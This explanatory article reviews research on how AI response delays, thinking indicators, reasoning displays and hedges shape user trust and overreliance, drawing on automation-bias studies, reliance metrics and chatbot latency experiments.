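# How signs of effort and hesitation in AI systems affect trust and overreliance

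## What effort cues are, and how to tell whether one helps

An effort cue is anything in the delivery of an AI system's answer that a user can take as a sign of how hard the system worked, such as a delay, a "thinking" message or a page of visible reasoning. A hesitation cue is anything a user can take as a sign of doubt, such as a pause, an "um", a visible change of answer or the words "I'm not sure". Psychologists, designers and computer scientists study both because a cue can change whether people believe an answer and act on it, even when the answer stays the same. Much of the vocabulary in this research comes from older studies of pilots and plant operators who worked with automated aids.

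Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether leaving a flat two months before the lease ends means paying the remaining rent. The chatbot runs on a reasoning model, a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. For about twenty seconds before the answer appears, a dot pulses beside the word "Thinking", and short lines about lease terms and a landlord's duty to look for a new tenant appear and disappear below it. The lines are then hidden behind a label showing the number of seconds, and the answer appears a few words at a time. It begins with "probably not the full amount" and ends with a note that the rule varies by place.

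Nearly every part of this is a cue. The wait before the answer starts is the time to first token (a token is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step), while response time can be measured to the last word. The pulsing dot is a thinking indicator, like typing dots or a spinner. The short lines are a reasoning summary, which many products show instead of the full intermediate text, called the reasoning trace. Streaming displays the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which looks rather like a person typing. "Probably" is a hedge. Users may interpret some of these cues differently. The tenant may read the twenty-second pause as care or as difficulty, so the same pause can be an effort cue for one user and a hesitation cue for another.

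Users wait mostly because a language model writes its tokens one after another, and each takes a little computing time. If a model writes two thousand tokens of intermediate text before answering, the user has to wait for all of them. The *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI's technical description of its models, attributes this intermediate text to reinforcement learning, which trains the models to try different strategies and recognise mistakes in a long chain of thought before they respond.

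Other delays have nothing to do with the question. Requests queue when many people are using a service, and a web search or a poor connection adds more delay. Settings also affect how long a model takes. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (its release notes), by September 2026 users could choose both the model and its reasoning effort in voice and text chat. OpenAI cautions in its *Model Release Notes* that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models" because it tunes each one separately. Developers can also request a concise or a detailed reasoning summary, according to documentation quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. The thread includes a report of a fault that left the concise summaries empty on several models. The amount of reasoning a user sees can therefore vary for reasons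 unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Following the machine

The obvious danger is that the tenant accepts a wrong answer without checking it. This would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists were already measuring it in flight simulators in the 1990s.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The details below come from Skitka's *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a bank of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and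 displayed what to do, but it missed six and gave a false prompt on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges never did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (about 65%), even though the same screen showed the correct reading, and only one student followed none. In Skitka's terms, missing an event because the aid gave no prompt is an omission error, and obeying a false prompt is a commission error. The tenant who acts on a wrong answer makes a commission error. Researchers who study AI advice usually call this overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output.

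Yet the students with the aid did better overall, getting 88.67% of their responses right, compared with 83.68% for those without it. The aid's prompts were correct 94% of the time, and its help with routine events outweighed the harm on the rest. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its prompts were correct.

In a follow-up, Skitka tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each prompt. The second result suggests that the line under many chat windows reminding users to check important facts may not help much. Only explaining both kinds of error to students helped. Those who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six false prompts, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many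 unannounced events.

Pilots did no better in a related trial than students earning course credit, who may not care much about a pretend aircraft. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alert system announced a false engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. The same pilots then wrote on a questionnaire that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

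*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of automation bias, distinguishes a weak form, in which a person never consults contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. An effort cue could plausibly contribute to either. A long wait might persuade the tenant that opening the lease is unnecessary. A page of fluent reasoning might persuade a tenant who has read the lease, and seen a clause that contradicts the answer, to disregard that clause. A link to the relevant law would help only the tenant who had not opened the lease.

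### Trust and reliance

The pilots' actions did not match what they wrote. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains how this can happen. It defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the machine or its output. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes what the person intends to do, but the person can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on.

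Lee and See were concerned about both overtrust, which is trust beyond what a system can do, and distrust, which is trust that falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration". Research on language models mostly uses that word for the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

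They also describe a less discussed property, resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust varies with what the system can do. A user with poor resolution trusts a chatbot about equally on arithmetic, tenancy law and last week's news, even if it is much more accurate on some of these than others. A cue can fail to improve resolution without anyone noticing. If a thinking message makes people trust every answer a little more, it may bring an overly sceptical user's average trust closer to the right level without helping that user tell good answers from bad ones.

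In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. The experimenters most often measured automation bias as agreement with wrong AI recommendations. Some found very large effects. When 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI-generated scores, a wrong score cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Other experimenters found no general tendency to follow the AI; their participants mainly took advice that fitted what they already believed. Romeo and Conti also conclude that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system but often do little to improve the accuracy of their decisions.

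Some of the variation in results may come from who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies showed automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did had used online crowd workers with nothing at stake, on tasks such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. This is a reasonable concern about the evidence, including many chatbot experiments. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts reading mammograms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Waits, indicators and hedges are all part of the interface.

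### Counting what users accept

To find out whether a cue helps, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, a model that gets some of them wrong, and a record of which outputs each user accepted. From these come three quantities:

- *R*, the share of right outputs accepted = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs shown
- *W*, the share of wrong outputs accepted = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown
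- discrimination = *R* − *W*

*W* measures overreliance. Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, or 1 − *R*. Discrimination is how much more often the user accepts right outputs than wrong ones, or *R* − *W*. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, accepts nothing or decides by tossing a coin. The students in the flight simulator responded correctly to about 94% of the events that the aid announced correctly and obeyed 65% of its false prompts, so their discrimination was roughly 29 percentage points.

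Ordinary chat logs cannot provide these numbers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 user replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. But the logs don't show which answers were right or what users did outside the chat. A user who checks an answer elsewhere without saying so and a user who simply believes it are both counted as accepting it.

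Researchers also disagree about which cases belong in the denominator. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 experiments and found several rival measures. Under the plain count above, a person who already held the same mistaken view as the AI counts as overreliant, although the AI changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 studies, experimenters therefore asked people for their own answer first, which lets researchers look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree.

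*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer only 34% of the time (*R*). People whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong answer 20% of the time (*W*), so discrimination on these cases was only 14 points. Refusing good advice did these people more harm than taking bad advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer is probably harder to persuade than the tenant, who asked because he had no answer, so counting over all outputs seems to suit chatbots better. But the two methods measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

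### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, and a decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without any cue, the user accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The user therefore accepts 60 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, for a total of 70 correct decisions.

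The designers then try two cues. Cue A might be an impressive "thinking hard" message before every answer, which makes the user more willing to accept whatever follows. Cue B might be an expression of doubt that appears mostly on wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions if 80 of 100 answers are right | Correct decisions if 50 of 100 answers are right |
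|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70 | 62.5 |
| Cue A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 76 | 55 |
| Cue B | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 78 | 75 |

With *p* for the share of the model's answers that are right, the last two columns come from one formula:

share of correct decisions = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*)

Berger and colleagues use a longer version that also takes in how often the person is right unaided.

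With the accurate model both cues look like improvements. With the weak model cue A leaves the user worse off than no cue at all, while cue B still helps. The formula gives the point at which cue A turns. It raises *R* by 15 points and *W* by 30, so it pays only while right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, which is to say while the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Cue B raises *R* and lowers *W*, so it helps at any level of accuracy. (All this assumes that the user's habits stay the same when the model gets worse. Over a long enough run of bad answers they might not.)

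This is why a rise in trust is neither good nor bad by itself. Cue A could raise trust ratings equally with both models, helping in one case and doing harm in the other. The same can happen within a single product. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time overall may be right nearly always on simple questions and half the time on hard ones, and the same user may ask both kinds.

Ratings can also be misleading. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, participants preferred and trusted plain explanations more than designs that made them think harder about the AI's suggestion, even though the more demanding designs were the ones that reduced overreliance. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings and behaviour can also diverge with reasoning traces.

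The count of correct decisions is also flawed, because it rewards blind acceptance. A user who accepted all 100 answers from the accurate model would make 80 correct decisions, more than with either cue, but would also accept all 20 wrong answers. For the same reason, cue A scores higher than cue B once the model is right more than about 83% of the time. The count also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they seldom are. If the tenant rejects a right answer, he spends ten minutes looking it up, but if he accepts a wrong one, he may pay two months' rent that he does not owe. With the accurate model, cue A keeps the user from rejecting 12 right answers but leads him to accept 6 more wrong ones, so it does net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than twice as bad as a wrong rejection.

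An evaluator can separate a user's general readiness to accept answers from the ability to tell right from wrong by using two measures from signal detection theory, the statistics of picking signals out of noise, as Berger and colleagues do. *R* serves as the hit rate and *W* as the false-alarm rate, and the function *z* converts each share into a score on the normal curve. The ability to discriminate is *d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*), and the readiness to accept is *c* = −½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)], where a lower value means a readier user. In the invented example, the user without a cue has a *d′* of 0.67 and a *c* of −0.34. Cue A makes the user readier to accept, lowering *c* to −1.06, and worse at discriminating, lowering *d′* to 0.44. Cue B about doubles *d′* to 1.37 and makes the user slightly warier, with a *c* of −0.16.

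Which of these changes people need depends on the task. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. The AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51% of the time, so simply taking more of the advice would have helped, and a crude cue of type A might have too. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88% of the time, against 84% for the AI. Accepting more of the advice across the board would have helped them little. To improve, they would have had to get much better at spotting when the AI was wrong.

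## What people infer when a person or a machine takes its time

Before chatbots were common, psychologists had evidence that people can take a slow answer as a sign of either care or difficulty. That evidence comes from studies of poems, quiz answers, travel websites and football forecasts, so how people interpret a chatbot's delay depends largely on which of these its answer most resembles.

### Time as a sign of care

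The effort heuristic is the habit of judging the quality of something, which can be hard to assess directly, by the time or work that went into it. Kruger and colleagues (2004) tested this in *The effort heuristic* by giving everyone the same poem but telling some readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and expected a magazine to pay more for it. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people two abstract paintings and said that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, swapping the figures for half of the group. People tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts did so as much as novices.

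In a third experiment, people rated medieval armour from pictures. They rated a piece higher when told the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the gap was wider when the picture was blurry. So people relied more on effort when they couldn't see the armour clearly. The tenant is in much the same position, because he asked the chatbot about something he could not judge himself.

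People have some reason to judge work by how long it took. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of research on how people judge art, points out that longer work usually does produce better results, other things being equal. But the effect of time on people's judgments has only partly replicated. When Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, the painting result held up, but the poem result failed to replicate on the first attempt and was mixed on a revised one. One possible reason is that everyone in the painting experiment saw two durations side by side, while each reader of the poem saw only one and had nothing to compare it with.

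Effort can also have no effect on how people judge a work, or make them judge it less favorably. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some people to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and the two groups drew correspondingly different conclusions from the same information about effort. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had students rate amateur drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect". People seem to need a theory of how good work is made before they can infer anything from the time spent on it.

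### Showing the work on a website

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value a search more when they can watch it happen. They had 266 people look for the same flight on a copy of a popular travel site. Some got the results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds with a progress bar. Half of those who waited also saw a changing list of the airline sites being searched and the fares "found" so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

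Longer waits lowered people's ratings of the service. Showing the work raised the average rating from 4.96 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, with an increase at every length of wait, so the benefit came from the display rather than the wait. In a second experiment, 118 people each tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60.

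People may simply have learned from the display that the site was searching a lot of places. To check this in their third experiment, Buell and Norton showed some people a list of about 100 sites before the search began, then hid the search itself.

| What the user experienced | Rated value (out of 7) | Sites the user thought had been searched |
|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 | 19 |
| List of sites, then instant results | 4.97 | 25 |
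| 30-second wait, progress bar only | 3.82 | 21 |
| List of sites, then 30-second wait | 4.49 | 53 |
| 30-second wait with the work on show | 5.13 | 28 |

People who saw the list and then waited valued the site less than people who watched it work, even though they believed it had searched almost twice as many places. People tended to value the site more when they felt it had worked hard for them and were grateful for that. Buell and Norton asked about effort and gratitude after asking about value, so the ratings fit their account but don't quite prove which came first. In a fourth experiment, they set the number of sites searched to either 3 or 36. Users noticed the difference, but it had no reliable effect on how they rated the service.

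Visible effort can lower ratings when the result is poor. On an invented dating site, 280 people received a "perfect match" with a compatibility score of 96.4% and a photograph that earlier raters had found attractive, average or unattractive. With an attractive photograph, 15 seconds of visible searching produced the highest ratings of any condition. With an unattractive one, the site scored 2.47 after visible searching, compared with 3.24 when it gave the same match instantly. Users apparently concluded that a service that tries hard and still fails is not very good.

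This limit may protect chatbot users less than it protected the daters. People can tell at a glance that a photograph doesn't appeal to them, but the tenant can't tell that an answer about his lease is wrong, so visible work would probably still improve his opinion of a wrong answer that reads well. Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, which is closer to trust than to reliance. Their experiments don't show whether people would check a flight price less carefully after watching the search.

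### Time as a sign of doubt

In conversation, listeners usually take a pause before an answer as a sign that the speaker is less likely to know it. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and played the recordings to listeners, who judged how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer pause or were spoken with a rising tone. When the speaker had said something like "I don't know", the effect reversed, and listeners thought a speaker who paused longer was more likely to know the answer. Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that the pause lasted either one second or five, and found the same pattern. Filling the pause with an "um" or "uh" strengthened the pattern.

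The two halves of this result make sense together if listeners take a pause to mean that the speaker is searching their memory. A fact that takes five seconds to find is probably shaky, but someone who searches for five seconds before giving up presumably had some reason to think they knew it. Extra seconds on a quiz question mostly show that the answer did not come easily, unlike extra hours on a painting, which can improve it.

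People sometimes judge someone more favorably for showing doubt. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment by Critcher and colleagues about two people who each find a wallet full of cash and keep it. Observers judged the one who decided slowly to be less dishonest, because the delay suggested an inner conflict. The paper also describes a study by Kupor and colleagues in which people thought better of a decision when the decider had put more thought into it, but only if the decision was difficult. For easy decisions, more thought tended to look worse, though not reliably.

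Whether people favour deliberation also depends on the decision. *Deciding to be authentic*, by Oktar and Lombrozo, reports five preregistered experiments. In the first, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and careful analysis for others. Oktar and Lombrozo suggest that people link gut feeling with being true to oneself, and so favour it where authenticity matters. On this view, if a friend needs a week to decide whether she loves someone, the delay itself reveals something about her feelings. People probably don't expect authenticity from a chatbot, so deliberating over personal questions may count against it less than it would against a friend, but these experiments were about people deciding for themselves.

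### Slow algorithms

Efendić and colleagues tested whether people interpret a machine's delays as they do a person's, in seven studies with 1,928 people and two more reported in a supplement. In the first, participants imagined being university admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do. For each applicant, they consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast, and read how quickly the prediction had come, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause". They rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from the algorithm. The second study found the same with sales forecasts.

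In their explanation, an observer infers effort from a slow response, then compares that effort with how hard the task should be for whoever is doing it. If the task should be hard, effort reassures the observer, who takes it to mean that the job was done properly. Effort on a task that should be easy doesn't reassure the observer and may look odd.

The third study measured each step on 486 people. About 81% of those asked about humans said predicting sales was difficult for humans, and about 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy for algorithms. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. The more effort they thought a colleague had made, the more accurate they thought the prediction was, but for the algorithm, perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated. Participants rated the slow colleague's accuracy at 4.85 out of 7 and the quick colleague's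 at 3.34. They rated the slow algorithm's at 4.69 and the quick algorithm's at 4.91.

The paper's title needs qualifying. Slowness raised the human's rating by a point and a half and lowered the algorithm's by about a fifth of a point. Even the slow algorithm was rated close to the slow colleague and far above the quick colleague. Most of the contrast comes from people's low opinion of a colleague who answers a hard question immediately.

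Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. If people learn nothing about an algorithm's accuracy from its effort, they should trust slow and fast algorithms equally, so something else must account for the penalty for slowness. They suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of "bugginess", meaning a software fault, and leave the idea for others to test. This is a third interpretation of slowness, besides care and doubt, and people seldom apply it to one another.

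If difficulty is what matters, a hard task should make a slow algorithm look better. Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, tested this by describing some predictions as easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and others as very difficult, because only one or two were. People rated slow answers as more accurate on the difficult predictions. On the easy ones, they rated slow answers as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. These results only partly support the account, because people still treated slow colleagues more favourably than slow algorithms when the difficulty was the same, so something about being a machine mattered as well. The difficult predictions were also hard because information was missing, which more computing can't supply. Extra work might well help with other kinds of difficulty, such as a badly drafted clause in a lease.

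In one of the later studies, 200 people said that they were more inclined to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague when it had been slow. A further 50 who heard nothing about its speed answered much like those told that it was fast, which suggests that slowness reduces trust in an algorithm, rather than speed increasing it. In the last study, people chose three of twelve football predictions to bet on, with a small bonus for each correct one. They could see how long the algorithm had supposedly taken to make each prediction, either about one to three seconds or about eleven to thirteen. They chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the times at random, so choosing by speed could not have helped anyone win. The preference for fast predictions was stronger among Americans (67.6%), who knew less about the English league in question, than among Britons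 (59.3%). As with the blurry armour, people relied more on time when they had less other information.

The penalty for slow algorithms grew as people saw more predictions. In the fifth study, each person saw twelve predictions in a row, either all fast or all slow. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points below the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 below it on the last. In one of the two supplementary studies, though, people reading about predictors of average expertise rated both the human and the algorithm as more accurate when they were slow. When the predictors were experts, speed made no difference to the ratings.

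### Using the wait to think

Participants in the studies by Efendić and colleagues read about a delay but did not experience it. People who wait can use the time. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, thought this might matter for grave decisions, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. They proposed that speed, though useful in a word processor, could be the wrong goal for software that advises on such decisions.

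*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes the experiments, in which people made simple visual judgments with an algorithm's advice, some online and some in person. When the algorithm was slower, people followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. This is the pattern of cue B in the invented example, which designers should hope for. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

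This is the best result in the early research on delays, but it may not apply to chatbots. Participants could study the picture and form their own view while they waited, whereas a person asking about a drug's side effects may not know enough to do that. The experiments also compared good algorithms with bad ones. A chatbot user has to notice the occasional wrong answer from a system that is usually right, which is harder, and Park's result doesn't show that waiting helps with that.

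Displays of work may have a drawback. The tenant could use the twenty-second wait to find the early termination clause in his lease. If he instead watches short lines about lease terms appear and disappear, he gets an impression of effort but loses the chance to form an opinion first. Buell and Norton's display and Park's empty wait may therefore have opposite effects, although none of these experiments compared the two.

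In another laboratory study, *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) paid 116 students to make judgments with advice from an AI that answered either quickly or slowly. Some tasks called for quick, intuitive thinking and others for slow, deliberate thinking. On both kinds of task, slower responses were associated with lower algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. This conflicts with the main finding of Efendić and colleagues. Lower aversion shows that people gave the advice more weight, but not why. They might have thought it over more carefully, or the wait might have impressed them, and only more careful thought would help them when the advice was wrong.

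The difference matters because managers could act on such results. In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, a Maastricht University article for a general audience, Efendić suggests adjusting an algorithm's response time so that staff trust it more, because algorithms tend to predict better than people. As with cue A, this helps only as long as the algorithm is right often enough.

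### Care, doubt or fault in a chatbot

How a user interprets a slow chatbot should depend first on how hard the question seems for a machine. Efendić and colleagues argue that people think of algorithms as tools that follow fixed procedures, which makes anything resembling a calculation look easy. Many questions people ask a language model don't look like calculations. Weighing a landlord's duties against an awkwardly worded clause seems to call for judgment, so a tenant could take a pause there as a sign of care. If he asks how many days are left until the end of June and waits twenty seconds, he'll more likely suspect a fault. The same chatbot can get both questions within a minute. Experiments that delay a chatbot's replies test this more directly than forecasts from StatCast can.

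Users can also misjudge which tasks are hard for a computer. Efendić and colleagues give the example of recognising images, which is effortless for people but was long difficult for computers. People who judge difficulty by human standards will sometimes think a system is faulty when it just needs more time, or think it is being careful when a crowded server is causing the delay.

How people react to a wait also depends on how fast they expect the system to be. Buell and Norton found that the benefit of visible work began to fade after about 30 seconds on the travel site and 15 on the dating site, and they suspect that users were used to flight searches taking longer. They note that Google users expect results in a fraction of a second. Someone who has chosen a reasoning model and knows what it does will find a twenty-second wait ordinary, but someone used to two-second replies will tend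 to put it down to a fault if it is not explained. Since the penalty for a slow algorithm grew within only twelve predictions, regular users may react to delays differently from the first-time users whom experimenters usually recruit.

Doubt seems the least likely interpretation of a silent wait. Efendić et al. point out that if their participants had taken slowness as doubt, they would have preferred quick predictions from colleagues, but they preferred slow ones. Listeners in the quiz experiment heard doubt because a person either knows the answer to such a question or doesn't, and because a human voice added an "um" or a rising tone to the pause. A chatbot that takes a long time to name the capital of Mongolia might give the same impression, especially if it speaks. If it takes a long time to review a lease while displaying a pulsing dot and lines about the landlord's duties, most people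 would probably take the wait as a sign of care, whether or not the answer was right.

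## Setting the wait and what is shown during it

A language model needs some time to begin an answer. A designer can't shorten that wait much but can always lengthen it, and has to show something on the screen during it, even if only a blinking cursor. How long to wait and what to show are separate choices, but some experiments change both at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the results.

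### Chatbots that could answer at once

Before language models, a typical customer-service chatbot matched each message to a prepared reply in a fraction of a second, and some companies slowed theirs down on purpose. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) recount in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* that Lufthansa delayed the replies of its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast.

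Their own experiment tested whether such a delay helps. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 202 people from a student pool received an invented phone bill and asked a chatbot to find them a cheaper plan. It replied either within about 0.4 seconds or after 2.3 seconds on average. They then rated its social presence, meaning how much the exchange felt like warm, personal contact with someone. The delay raised the average rating from 3.12 to 3.80 out of 7 among people who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among those who had. Averaged over everyone, the delay seemed to have no effect. It hardly changed either group's intention to use the chatbot again.

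Gnewuch and colleagues attribute this to users' expectations. Novices compare the chatbot with friends on a messaging app, who take a while to type, while experienced users compare it with other chatbots, which at that time mostly answered at once. If they are right, the finding about experienced users is partly out of date, because anyone who has used a reasoning model has learned that a chatbot can take twenty seconds to answer. But the same two-second delay can still suit one user and annoy another.

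Social presence differs from trust, which *The Effect of Chatbots Response Latency on Users’ Trust* examined directly. It found that varying the delay with the message raised cognitive trust, which is based on beliefs about competence, but had no significant effect on affective trust, which is based on feeling.

Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, tried giving users a reason for the chatbot's speed. They showed 194 people recordings of a chat about astronomy, a subject most of them knew little about. The chatbot in the recording answered either almost instantly or after a delay that the researchers calculated for each sentence and added up:

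- *C* = 0.39 × words + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59
- delay in seconds = 0.2 × ln(*C* + 0.5) + 0.5, for *C* above zero

*C* is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a standard estimate of how hard a text is to read. A sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables has a *C* of 9.9 and is delayed by just under a second. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a much harder sentence of 30 words and 50 syllables is delayed by only a tenth of a second more. In practice, the formula adds about a second per sentence, regardless of the question or whether the answer is right.

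Half of the recordings also included a line of text before each answer. For the fast chatbot, the line described searching its knowledge base for the best match, and for the slow one, generating an answer with the latest AI model. The line raised trust in the fast chatbot from 5.58 to 6.04 out of 7. It made no reliable difference to trust in the slow one, which was 5.91 without the line and 5.81 with it. Perhaps people already expected a chatbot to take a moment, so only the fast replies needed explaining.

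The slow chatbot gave a false reason for its delay. The researchers had prepared all the answers beforehand and used the formula to set the delay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and call such messages "justifications" because they need not describe the real mechanism. People who saw a message still felt better informed about how the system worked, rating its transparency at 3.84, compared with 3.30 for those who did not. In a pretest with ten students, one felt that the chatbot was hiding something when a joking version of the message compared it to a witty librarian.

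These chatbots waited a few seconds at most. *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026) describes an older experiment by Moon with longer waits. Messages persuaded people most when they arrived after 5 to 10 seconds, and less within a second or after 13 to 18 seconds. The result suggests that a moderate wait might make advice more convincing regardless of its quality. Persuasion is also closer to reliance than any of the ratings above.

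### Two, nine or twenty seconds

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern with a language model in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. The 240 participants were American adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month. Each did three short tasks using GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half did creation tasks, in which they wrote a slogan for a school collaboration platform, thought up activities for distracted students, and filled in the missing middle of an article about learning languages. The rest did advice tasks, in which they suggested ways for a coworker to concentrate at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a job offer, and improved a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

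Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every answer, and their wait time stayed the same throughout. Two seconds is near the practical minimum for a language model. Nine is just under the ten seconds at which attention drifts, according to an old usability guideline, and twenty is realistic for a reasoning model. The software requested the answer immediately, held the text back until the time was up, and then released it at 25 tokens a second, so the model did no more work during a longer wait. Users saw a pulsing cursor and no message, because the researchers wanted to know whether time alone would act as a cue.

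| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness of the answers (out of 7) | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| People who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |
| People in the analysis | 79 | 80 | 81 |
| Longest typical wait allowed in the analysis | 2.4 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 24 seconds |

People rated the answers as less thoughtful after a 2-second wait than after 9 or 20 seconds, with no reliable difference between the two longer waits. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). Usefulness at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no significant effect on how clear or relevant people found the answers, or on how much they trusted them. Average trust was between 5.80 and 6.19 in every group.

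The length of the wait also made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent, or to how often they copied text, pasted it or started a new chat. People sent about 6.2 prompts on the creation tasks and 5.1 on the advice tasks. The type of task accounted for about four times as much of the variation in how useful people found the answers as the wait did.

More than a quarter of people who waited only two seconds reported a delay, while nearly a fifth of those who waited twenty seconds, several times over, reported none. Tan and colleagues suggest that some users took the pause for normal turn-taking or thinking, and so didn't count it as a delay. Others may have been focused on the task and forgotten the wait.

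The 140 people who had noticed a delay described how it affected them. The largest group, 63 people, said it made little or no difference. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, which was more common after the longer waits. About 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after twenty seconds and on advice tasks. One wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off". So users read the wait both as care and as a fault, as the research on forecasting algorithms would suggest. The researchers drew seven themes from the comments, and none was that the AI was unsure of its answer.

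Only five people, all in the nine-second group, described using the time to plan their next question or reread the instructions. This gives little reason to expect that chatbot users, who are waiting for text they asked the chatbot to write, will spend the wait thinking as Park's participants did with their visual tasks.

People may well have rated the answers as more thoughtful because they took the wait for deliberation, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Only people who had noticed a delay described what they made of it, and the question they answered gave thoughtfulness as an example. Tan and colleagues also don't compare the ratings of the 43 people who wrote about deliberation with everyone else's.

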